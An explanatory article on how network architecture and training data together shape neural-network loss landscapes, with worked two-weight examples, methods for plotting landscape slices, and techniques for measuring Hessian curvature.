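# How network architecture and training data together shape the loss landscape

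## What is a loss landscape, and how do the training data enter it?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, or weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sums. Training a network means changing its weights. The architecture stays fixed during training and consists of the number of layers, their widths, how they connect and which activation function they use.

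Training needs a measure of error. Engineers collect a set of examples, each of them an input x with its correct answer y (the label), run every input through the network, and score each output against its label with a loss function. The simplest one, squared error, is half the square of the difference. The loss is the average score over all the examples. For n examples, a network f and weights w, it is

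L(w; architecture, data) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where ℓ stands for the loss function. The architecture sits inside f, and the data are the xᵢ and yᵢ. Hold both of them fixed and L depends on the weights alone. With only two weights, one could draw it as a surface over a map, where the position on the map gives the weights and the height of the ground gives the loss. This surface is the loss landscape. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so nobody can look at the whole thing, but the vocabulary of valleys and passes carries over.

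Gradient descent is the standard method for reducing the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, subtracts the result from the weights, recomputes the gradient at the new weights, and repeats. Most training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisier but requires less computation.

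Gradient descent stops at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point may be a local minimum, where no small change of the weights lowers the loss, or a maximum. It may also be a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A local minimum is called spurious, or bad, if its loss is above the lowest the network can reach. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, recalls a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case efficiently, and says that worries about hard optimisation problems played a major part in driving researchers away from neural networks.

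Different kinds of critical points can be told apart by their curvature, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue is positive where the loss curves upward, negative where it curves downward, and zero where it is flat to second order. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate η. Near the bottom of a valley, in a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started.

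### Where the data drop out

The formula for L lists both the network and the training data after the semicolon, but people often mention only the network. They speak of "the landscape of a ResNet", an image network with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. The best-known picture in the field, from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017), shows the surfaces of a 56-layer ResNet with and without the shortcuts. Its caption names the network but not the data set, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The comparison is fair, since Li and colleagues trained every network in it on the same images. Their text also writes the loss as an average over examples. But a reader who sees only the picture can easily conclude that the surface depends on the network alone.

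Recent work still often neglects the role of training data. *Landscaper* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing loss landscapes, accurately describes a landscape as a height map whose points are copies of the model with perturbed parameters, but this description omits the data that determine the height. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), which tests how well language models can predict the outcome of training runs, found that the models rely much more on knowledge of networks and optimisers than on knowledge of how these interact with a particular data set. It links this to machine learning research more broadly, which has studied model design and training procedures more systematically than data.

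Some theoretical work has removed the labels from the loss altogether. In 2015 Choromanska and colleagues used seven simplifying assumptions to relate the loss of a deep network to the energy of a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet. Kawaguchi pointed out that the labels had vanished from the resulting formula, so the loss took the same value whatever they were. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still find the comparison with physical energy useful, but they list the dependence on data among the reasons not to take it literally.

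The omission also has practical consequences. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that most current methods for aligning AI systems (getting them to try to do what people want) work by shaping the training data. Fine-tuning on chosen examples does this explicitly, and training on human preferences does it indirectly. They say these methods aim to alter the loss landscape, so anyone who relies on them is assuming that we understand how data shape it.

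### Two weights, two data sets

A network with a single weight, f(x) = w·x, and squared error shows how the training data enter the loss. If a is the mean of x² over the examples, b is the mean of x·y and c is the mean of y², then the loss is L = ½(a·w² − 2b·w + c). This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = b/a and curvature a everywhere. The labels appear only in b and c, so changing them can shift the parabola sideways or up and down without changing its curvature.

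Now put two weights in a row: f(x) = w₁·w₂·x. This is a two-layer network with one unit in the hidden layer and no activation function. It can compute exactly the functions that the single weight could, and nothing else. The loss, with p = w₁·w₂, is

L = ½(a·p² − 2b·p + c)

and it is now a surface over a plane. The example is less artificial than it looks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, arrived at essentially the same surface by breaking a much larger linear network (one without activation functions) into independent pieces, each with its own value of b. In their setting that value measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs correlates with one pattern in the outputs.

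The slope of L is (a·p − b)·w₂ in the direction of w₁ and (a·p − b)·w₁ in the direction of w₂. Both slopes are zero wherever p = b/a, and also at the origin. The Hessian has a·w₂² and a·w₁² on its diagonal and 2a·p − b in its off-diagonal entries.

For data set A, the two points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a, b and c all equal 1, and the loss is ½(p − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. At the origin the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a saddle. From ½ at the origin, the loss falls along the line w₁ = w₂ towards the two branches and rises along w₁ = −w₂.

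The points on the hyperbola all have the same loss and compute the same function, f(x) = x, but their curvature differs. One eigenvalue is always zero, because moving along the valley floor does not change the loss. The other, the sharpness, is a·(w₁² + w₂²). It is smallest at the balanced minimum, where the two weights are equal in size and it equals 2|b|, or 2 for data set A. At (2, ½) it is 4.25, and at (10, 0.1) it is just over 100. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only below a sharpness of 20, so it could settle at (2, ½) but not at (10, 0.1). Sharpness also varies among the minima of longer chains of weights. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) gives the sharpness at any zero-loss point as the squared product of the weights multiplied by the sum of 1/wᵢ².

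The point on the hyperbola where training ends depends on where it starts. Saxe and colleagues showed that w₁² − w₂² stays constant as long as the steps are very small, so a start at (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is about 9.2. This no longer holds for large steps. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues proved in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) that for a range of learning rates just above the stability limit, the weights become steadily more balanced. The landscape is the same in all these runs, but the starting point and learning rate determine which part of it training visits.

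Data set B has one label flipped, so its points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The inputs are unchanged, so a is still 1; c is also still 1, but b is now 0. The loss becomes ½(p² + 1), which reaches its minimum of ½ wherever p = 0, that is, everywhere on the two axes. The origin, previously a saddle, is now a minimum where the two lines of minima cross. It is the flattest minimum because every entry of the Hessian there is zero.

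None of these minima is spurious, because the network cannot reach a loss below ½ on data set B. It always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, but the two opposite inputs in data set B have the same label. If we add a bias, an adjustable constant v, so that f(x) = w₁·w₂·x + v, the network fits data set B perfectly with v = 1 and p = 0. The difficulty of data set B therefore comes from the combination of data and architecture, and changing either one can remove it.

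Flipping labels has measurable effects in less trivial networks too. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) scattered 512 points over a square, gave each label to half of them, and then swapped labels between points. This produced data sets with the same class balance, some with the two classes finely interwoven and others with them in large patches. They trained the same 2,545-parameter network on each. The more interwoven the labels were, the more steeply the volume of low-loss weight settings shrank close to a trained solution.

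### The sample and its source

Data sets A and B could easily be two samples from one source. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and y equals x with probability 3/4 and −x otherwise. The mean of x·y over this distribution is then 0.5. The population loss is the average loss over the distribution, and its minima lie on the curve w₁·w₂ = 0.5. Training lowers the empirical loss, which is the average over the examples at hand. With two examples, b is 1 with probability 9/16, 0 with probability 6/16, and −1 with probability 1/16. When b is 0, the empirical landscape has no saddle at the origin, although the population landscape does. With 10,000 examples, b will typically be within 0.01 of 0.5, and the two landscapes are nearly the same.

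Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved that the gradients and Hessians of the training loss approach those of the population loss as the number of examples grows, with a gap of order √(P·log n / n) for P parameters and n examples. Once n exceeds P by a logarithmic factor, the critical points of the two losses match one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. This result limits how noisy the examples may be, and it requires every critical point of the population loss to have curvature clearly different from zero in every direction. Even the two-weight network fails the second condition, because its valley floor is flat along its length.

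Large networks often fail the counting condition as well. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) observe that deep networks often have about as many parameters as examples, or far more, and that the two losses may then behave very differently. Sample size can therefore change the surface a great deal. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained the same architecture on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three trained networks sit at viable minima on the surface computed from the 1% sample, but only the network trained on all the digits does so on the surface computed from the full set.

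### A third weight

Suppose the network trained on data set A has three weights in a row instead of two, so that p = w₁·w₂·w₃. The loss is still ½(p − 1)², and the network still computes only multiples of x. Near the origin, the loss is now approximately ½ − w₁·w₂·w₃. The origin is still a saddle, because the loss falls where the product of the weights is positive and rises where it is negative, but the saddle is much flatter because every second derivative there is zero. When every weight is 0.1, the loss is about 0.01 below its value at the origin with two weights, but only about 0.001 below it with three. The slope along each weight is also about ten times smaller with three weights, so training that starts near the origin can spend a long time on a plateau, where the loss barely improves.

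Kawaguchi proved a general version for linear networks with squared error. With two layers of weights, every saddle has at least one direction of negative curvature. With three or more layers, some saddles have none, and Huang and Deng note that these can be harder for gradient methods to escape. The same theorem shows that linear networks of any depth have no bad local minima, provided that the matrix of correlations between inputs and labels has full rank. The result therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. For networks with a single input and output, the condition means that b is not zero, which is true of data set A but not of data set B.

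Changing the data (two weights on data set B) and changing the architecture (three weights on data set A) both give a Hessian of zeros at the origin. One origin is a minimum and the other is a saddle, so the curvature at that point is not enough to tell them apart.

Whether adding layers makes a minimum sharper also depends on the data, even in a linear network. Ghosh and colleagues derived the sharpness at the balanced minimum of a linear network with N layers as N·σ^(2 − 2/N), where σ is the strength of the strongest input-output relation the network has to learn (with a = 1 in the small example, σ is the size of b). Going from two layers to three raises the sharpness from 2 to 3 when σ = 1 and from 10 to about 26 when σ = 5, but lowers it from 0.2 to about 0.14 when σ = 0.1.

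Here we can trace every feature of the surface to its origin because the whole loss can be written in one line of algebra. The loss of a network with an activation function and thousands of weights can't be written so simply, so researchers have had to rely on experiments and on theorems about special cases. They want to know which features of the surface depend on the data and which on the architecture, and how this affects where training gets stuck, how fast it runs and what solution it finds.

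## What can pictures of a loss landscape show?

The loss of the two-weight network can be plotted in full, but the loss of a network with a million weights can only be plotted in slices. A researcher picks a line or a plane through the space of weights, computes the loss at a grid of points on it, and plots the losses as heights. Each grid point is a complete network, evaluated on the data set. The picture depends on both the loss surface and where the slice runs.

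### Straight lines

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, introduced the simplest kind of slice. They took the weights before and after training and computed the loss at

w(t) = (1 − t) · w_start + t · w_end

for values of t between 0 and 1. On MNIST, networks with three different activation functions all gave a smooth downhill curve, nearly convex apart from a flat stretch at the start. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) met a low barrier near the start. They concluded that gradient descent succeeds on these tasks because the tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

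The two-weight network on data set A reproduces these shapes. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the loss falls at each quarter step, from 0.49 to 0.40, 0.24, 0.08 and 0. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both solutions on the same valley floor, but the loss halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), is 0.16 because the valley curves. A barrier on a straight line between two solutions therefore does not rule out a low-loss path around it.

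Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with newer networks, measuring the loss on test images. The MNIST curve was again nearly convex. For two networks on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line, and for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Frankle detected no fall before the endpoint. When the line started slightly later in training, from about step 16 of 62,560, a loss barrier separated the CIFAR-10 networks from their final weights. Frankle took these results as a sign that MNIST may be unusually easy. But the networks changed along with the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

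*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) trained the same network, with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, on between 10 and 60,000 images of clothing. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights at every data set size, even when training itself was unstable. A steady fall along this line is therefore weak evidence that a data set is easy.

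A long flat stretch is weak evidence too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, traced such stretches to the last layer's biases, which the network adds to the score of each class. In a ten-layer ReLU network whose parameters start close to zero, each layer's weights are at about half their final size halfway along the line, so together they pass on about a thousandth of the final signal. (A ReLU activation passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) The last-layer biases are already at half strength, so they outweigh the signal from the image. They found that the biases can differ between classes even when the data set is perfectly balanced.

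### Planes and the problem of scale

A plane needs a centre, usually the trained weights w*, and two directions d and e. Each direction is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and the plot shows

f(s, t) = L(w* + s·d + t·e).

It is hard to choose how long a step should be. If we multiply all the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10, the network computes the same function, but a step of a given length in the second layer now changes the output far more. In the two-weight network, adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss to 0.005 at (1, 1) and to 0.5 at (10, 0.1), although both points compute the same function.

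Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images. When they plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide. The apparent widths mostly reflected the size of the weights, and the small-batch solution did better on test images both times.

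Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales the random directions before drawing. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one output channel or unit. For filter j in layer i, they replace the random numbers d_ij by

d_ij · ‖w_ij‖ / ‖d_ij‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of squares). Every filter then moves in proportion to its own size. In the two-weight network each weight is its own filter, so a step of 0.1 might enlarge both weights by 10%, which raises the loss to 0.022 at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1) alike. After normalisation, the small-batch and large-batch solutions differed much less, and the flatter-looking ones had lower test error.

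Normalising is designed to remove the difference in sharpness between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but that difference determines whether gradient descent can settle at each point. A filter-normalised plot is therefore better suited to comparing how trained networks respond to weight perturbations than to predicting which learning rates will work.

### Depth, shortcuts and width on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues used these plots to compare ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers against the same networks without shortcut connections. They trained each network for 300 passes through the data and got the following errors.

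| Layers | Training error, with shortcuts | Test error, with shortcuts | Training error, without | Test error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| 110 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 8.73% | 16.44% |

At 20 layers the pictures with and without shortcuts looked much alike, each with a broad bowl around the solution. Without shortcuts, the 56-layer surface was rugged, with large regions where the slope did not point towards the solution in the centre, and the 110-layer surface was worse. With shortcuts, the low-loss region had almost the same shape and width at 110 layers as at 20. Widening the 56-layer network, with two, four or eight times as many filters per layer, also removed the ruggedness, even without shortcuts. (Why shortcuts help is a question about the speed of training, which comes later.)

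The pictures also suggested why the starting point matters. Untrained networks with standard random weights typically had a loss below 2.5, while the bowls in the smooth landscapes rose to 4 or more, so training would begin inside the bowl. In the deep networks without shortcuts, the bowl was shallower, and training probably began in the rugged part outside it. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer network without shortcuts.

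All of these networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the pictures show the effect of architecture but not of training data. The study leaves open whether a 56-layer network without shortcuts would look just as rugged on MNIST. Training settings also affected the pictures. The deep networks without shortcuts needed a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1. At the usual rate, the 56-layer network ended with a training error of 6.49%, compared with 0.70% at the lower rate. The loss surface was the same in both cases, but training ended at different points on it, and each plot shows only the area around one such point.

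### How a slice can mislead

Li and colleagues warned that their plots could hide humps in the loss surface. A hump in a slice is also present in the full surface, but a bowl-shaped slice means only that upward curvature dominates on average.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) showed in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that the expected curvature in a slice along random directions is proportional to the average of all the curvatures in the full space. Suppose a critical point has 100 directions, 99 with curvature 1 and one with curvature −10. The average is (99 − 10)/100 = 0.89, so a typical slice curves upward in every direction and the point looks like a minimum. Only about one random plane in 100 contains a direction that curves downward. Yet a step of length 1 in the direction with curvature −10 lowers the loss by 5, while the same step in a random direction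 raises it by about 0.45 on average.

Their example was a saddle with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and 800 of curvature −1. (Their printed Hessian has 900 negative entries, but their loss formula gives 800.) They drew 10,000 random planes through it, and only about 0.5% showed a saddle.

One suggestion is to draw the plane along two eigenvectors of the Hessian, those with the largest positive and the most negative eigenvalue. Software can find these without writing out the whole matrix. For a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two curvatures were 5,007.9 and −16.4. Random planes showed a minimum where the Hessian plane showed a saddle. DenseNet-121 is an image network of about seven million weights in which layers pass their outputs to many later layers. Its curvatures were 1,937.5 and −109.1, and at one point along the negative direction the training loss was less than a tenth of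 its value at the supposed minimum.

Li and colleagues checked for hidden curvature by mapping the ratio of the most negative to the most positive curvature across their plots, and they found the ratio very small wherever the surface looked convex. The ResNet-56 figures agree, since the most negative curvature has a magnitude of 16.4, about 0.3% of the most positive, 5,007.9. The ratio is much larger for DenseNet-121, at nearly 6%, and there the hidden direction led to a much lower training loss. But the lower point did badly on test images, so missing it may have done no harm in practice.

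Random planes are also bad at showing the path that training takes. Li and colleagues found that these planes capture almost none of the movement, because two random directions in a very large space are nearly perpendicular to the path. The two directions in which the weights moved most during training captured between 40% and 90% of the movement.

### More than two dimensions

Newer tools cover more dimensions and measure roughness numerically instead of leaving it to be judged by eye. *Landscaper*, the 2026 package mentioned earlier, computes the loss on a grid along two to five of the main Hessian directions. A five-dimensional surface can't be viewed directly, so the package summarises it with a merge tree. If water rose from below the surface, a pool would appear at each minimum, and two pools would join when the water reached the saddle between them. The tree records which pools join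 and at what height. From it the package computes a roughness score, SMAD, which is low for smooth surfaces. The calculation takes the depth of each pool at the point where it joins another, scales this by the total range of the loss and by the pool's share of the grid, and averages the results.

Adding dimensions to a slice can change whether basins appear separate. In some networks that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, basins that looked separate in a three-dimensional slice were parts of a single valley in five dimensions, so the barrier between them was an artifact of the slice. In networks where one Hessian direction was much steeper than all the others, the extra dimensions made almost no difference. Five dimensions are still very few compared with the number of weights, and the number of loss computations grows quickly with each added dimension. With 11 points per axis, a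 plane needs 121 computations and a five-dimensional grid needs 161,051.

The score also needs careful interpretation. Removing the shortcuts from a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 raised the average SMAD about 40-fold, from 0.00015 to 0.0057. But the second figure had a spread of 0.0098 across training runs, larger than the average itself, and Li and colleagues had seen hardly any difference at that depth. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

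Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, map many solutions at once rather than the area around one. They trained four kinds of network from 75 random starts each, kept the 48 best solutions per training method, and placed them on a plane so that similar sets of weights lie close together. They also searched for low-loss paths between solutions. Solutions found by small-batch gradient descent had lower barriers between them than solutions found by a method that uses curvature to choose its steps. All four networks were trained on MNIST, so the data again did not vary.

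### The same network on two data sets

To see what the data contribute, we need to compare two data sets while keeping the architecture, the loss function, and the method of choosing and scaling the directions the same. The effect can be large. In the two-weight network, the loss along the line from the origin to (1, 1) falls from ½ to 0 on data set A but rises from ½ to 1 on data set B.

There are few published comparisons of this kind. *Landscaper* compared networks trained on 1,000, 5,000 and all of the CIFAR-10 images, and the one trained on 1,000 had the roughest surface. But the training time, weight decay and other settings changed along with the number of images. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) gives a cleaner comparison of different problems. For models that learn to solve physics problems, raising one physical parameter increased the error from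 low to high and changed the surface from a smooth funnel to a flatter, rougher bowl. At intermediate values, the surface's shape varied a lot from one random start to the next.

Loss landscapes are harder to compare when the datasets have different numbers of classes. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) shows pictures of a small convolutional network's loss surface on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and calls the two surfaces "quite different". With cross-entropy loss, a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred, so the heights would differ even if the shapes were the same.

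Randomising a data set's labels avoids this. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, trained convolutional networks on images with either true or random labels. They measured how far they could move from a solution in a random direction before the loss rose by 0.05. On MNIST the average distance was 45.4 with true labels and 6.9 with random labels, and on CIFAR-10 it was 17.0 and 5.7. Their surface plots of training accuracy have broad flat regions for the true labels on MNIST and sharp wells for the random ones. They did not use filter normalisation, so if the two kinds of label lead to weights of different sizes, that may explain part of the gap in distances.

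In *In Search of a Data Transformation That Accelerates Neural Field Training*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied neural fields. A neural field is a network that memorises a single image: it receives the position of a pixel and returns its brightness. They trained one such network, SIREN, on photographs and on copies with the pixels shuffled at random. Shuffling keeps the same positions and brightness values but changes which value goes with which position. They measured accuracy in decibels, where higher is better, and plotted the loss on planes through the points where training reached 30 and 50 decibels.

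Early in training, the shuffled images had the worse loss surface, with a narrow minimum and no clear path to it. They took about 850 steps to reach 30 decibels, against about 106 for the originals. Later, the originals had the worse surface. On the straight line from the 30-decibel point to the 50-decibel point, the lowest accuracy averaged 28.3 decibels for the shuffled images and 15.3 for the originals, a squared error roughly twenty times as large. The shuffled images also reached 50 decibels first, after about 1,100 steps against 1,370. So even for one network and one pair of data sets, which surface is easier depends on which part of it we draw.

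The effect of rearranging an image's pixels also depends on the architecture. Sorting the pixels by brightness and laying them out in a zigzag made SIREN train about 18 times faster on one set of photographs, but slowed down Instant-NGP, a network that stores information about positions in a grid.

All of these comparisons draw a separate plane for each trained network, but in the MNIST comparison described earlier, Fan and colleagues plotted both surfaces on a single plane through all three trained networks. Both pictures use the same weights, so differences of scale can't explain why two of the three minima disappear. The method only works where the same weights make sense for both data sets, and it still shows just one plane.

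## How is the shape of a loss landscape measured?

A plot shows two directions at a time, or five at most. The Hessian contains the curvature in every direction, though only at a single setting of the weights. Most measurements of a landscape's shape are therefore measurements of the Hessian.

### Two sources of curvature

Take a network with one output f and a single training example. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss along the weight wⱼ is ℓ′ · ∂f/∂wⱼ, where ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Both factors depend on the weights, so differentiating again with respect to wₖ gives two terms:

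∂²ℓ/∂wⱼ∂wₖ = ℓ″ · (∂f/∂wⱼ)(∂f/∂wₖ) + ℓ′ · ∂²f/∂wⱼ∂wₖ

The Hessian of the training loss is the average of this expression over all the examples. Averaging the first part gives the Gauss-Newton term, which uses only first derivatives of the network's output. Averaging the second part gives the residual term, which multiplies the network's second derivatives by ℓ′, a measure of the remaining error.

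The inputs affect both terms, because the derivatives of f differ from one input to the next. With squared error or two-class cross-entropy, changing the labels while keeping the weights fixed changes only the residual term, because ℓ′ contains the label y and ℓ″ does not. For squared error, ℓ′ = f − y and ℓ″ = 1. For two-class cross-entropy, ℓ′ = q − y and ℓ″ = q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network gives to class 1. The Gauss-Newton term changes later, when training on the new labels moves the weights.

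In the two-weight network, the Gauss-Newton term has diagonal entries a·w₂² and a·w₁² and off-diagonal entries a·p. The residual term has zero diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries a·p − b. At the origin on data set A, the Gauss-Newton term is zero, so the saddle's curvatures of 1 and −1 come from the residual term. At the solution (1, 1), the residual term is zero, so the curvatures of 2 and 0 come from the Gauss-Newton term. The Gauss-Newton term's curvature along any direction is an average of squares times ℓ″. If ℓ″ is never negative, as with these two losses, this average can't be negative, so any negative curvature must come from the residual term.

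At a perfect fit, ℓ′ is zero for every example, so the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton term, as Böttcher and Wheeler note. Sagun and colleagues argue that the residual term can also be small without a perfect fit, if the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives they multiply. This happens at the minima for data set B, where the network misses both labels by 1 but the second derivatives for the two examples have opposite signs, so the products cancel.

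Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found that the residual term of the Hessian was never negligible in image networks with millions of weights, and was sometimes larger than the Gauss–Newton term. Cross-entropy may be part of the reason. The residual term scales with ℓ′ and the Gauss–Newton term with ℓ″. When the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, ℓ′ has size 0.01 and ℓ″ is 0.0099, so both terms shrink at about the same rate, and a better fit does not by itself make the residual term relatively small.

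### Counting flat directions

Each example adds curvature to the Gauss-Newton term along only one direction, the gradient of the output for that example. N examples can therefore add curvature in at most N directions, so with M weights, at least M − N of the term's eigenvalues are zero.

A network with K outputs has up to K such directions per example, so the minimum number of zero eigenvalues becomes M − N·K. One of Papyan's networks had 28 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, which leaves at least 27.5 million zeros. Repetitive data leave more, because examples can share directions. The two examples in data set A have output gradients (w₂, w₁) and (−w₂, −w₁), which lie on one line, so they curve the loss in one direction instead of two. Sagun and colleagues expected data that fall into a few tight classes to give only about as many large eigenvalues as there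 are classes.

These zeros belong to the Gauss-Newton term. The residual term can turn them into small positive or negative curvatures, so the full Hessian may have far fewer exact zeros.

### Measuring curvature without the matrix

The Hessian of a network with 28 million weights has 784 trillion entries, which would take up about three petabytes at four bytes each. The standard methods avoid computing the full matrix by using only its product with a chosen vector v. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v.

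*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software package for such measurements, computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. On data set A with v = (1, 0), the dot product is (p − 1)·w₂, or w₁w₂² − w₂. Its derivatives are w₂² and 2w₁w₂ − 1. Both equal 1 at (1, 1), so the first column of the Hessian there is (1, 1).

Pearlmutter's 1994 paper *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* estimated that multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as one gradient. Estimates for current software are higher. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives roughly two gradients for a method that applies forward-mode differentiation to the gradient calculation. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, counted nine matrix multiplications per linear layer for the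 usual method in PyTorch, compared with three for a gradient.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximated the product of the Hessian and a vector v using only gradients. They subtracted the gradient at w − εv from the gradient at w + εv and divided by 2ε. This takes two gradient computations and worked on language models with up to 100 billion weights. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference. At the best ε, they reported a typical error of around 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers, but around 10⁻² with the 16-bit format bfloat16.

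Power iteration uses Hessian-vector products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length 1, and repeats, using one product per round. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the ratio of the vector's component along the first eigenvector to its component along the second doubles every round and grows about 1,000-fold in ten rounds. If they are 10 and 9.9, the ratio takes about 70 rounds to double.

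The Lanczos method makes better use of the same Hessian-vector products. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian and subtracts the parts that lie along the previous two vectors. The coefficients from m steps fill a small m × m matrix, whose largest and smallest eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. Papyan's version holds only three vectors in memory, but rounding errors produce "ghost" eigenvalues, which are spurious copies of real ones. Keeping every earlier vector and correcting each new vector against them fixes this, though 90 steps then require storing 90 vectors, each as long as the list of weights.

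The same method can estimate the whole spectrum, that is, how many eigenvalues lie near each value. It replaces each eigenvalue of the small matrix with a narrow bump, weights the bumps, and averages the result over several random starting vectors. Each step needs one matrix-vector product, so ten starts of 90 steps need 900. Granziol and Juarev measured about 9.4 seconds per product for a 32-billion-weight model on eight GPUs with 64 text sequences, so 900 products would take over two hours. The Lanczos bookkeeping added less than 2% to the time of the products.

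Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H, the sum of its eigenvalues, by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors v whose entries are each 1 or −1. The terms from the off-diagonal entries of H average to zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries. At (1, 1) on data set A, where every entry of the Hessian is 1, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 4 and the other two give 0, so the average is 2, which is the trace. Each draw requires one Hessian-vector product. Böttcher and Wheeler showed that the curvature of the loss along random lines, which can be computed from loss values alone, gives the same kind of estimate.

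Treating each layer's block of the Hessian separately is a shortcut that ignores curvature between layers, and it can give large errors. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), it would give curvatures of 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0. When Granziol and Juarev tested the shortcut on language models, they found errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

The choice of examples also affects the measurement, and it affects the most negative curvatures more than the largest. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten random batches for the same language model, after rescaling the Hessian by the step sizes of the optimiser Adam. The largest eigenvalue and its direction hardly changed from batch to batch, but the directions of most negative curvature were nearly perpendicular to one another. A small batch also exaggerates negative curvature. Suppose one batch has curvatures −1 and 1 along two directions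 and another has 1 and −1. Each has a minimum of −1, but their average has no curvature along either direction. Cai and colleagues therefore drew a fresh batch at every step and searched for the smallest constant that, when added to all the curvatures, keeps a vector from growing without bound.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that these numbers depend on the choice of weights as much as on the function the network computes. They used the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies one ReLU layer's weights by a positive number α and divides the next layer's by α without changing the function. Curvatures within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second grow by α². They proved that any minimum with non-zero curvature has equivalents that compute the same function and are arbitrarily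 sharp.

In the two-weight network, this rescaling moves the weights along the valley floor. At (α, 1/α) on data set A, the Hessian has diagonal entries 1/α² and α² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so the sharpness is α² + 1/α², which has no upper limit.

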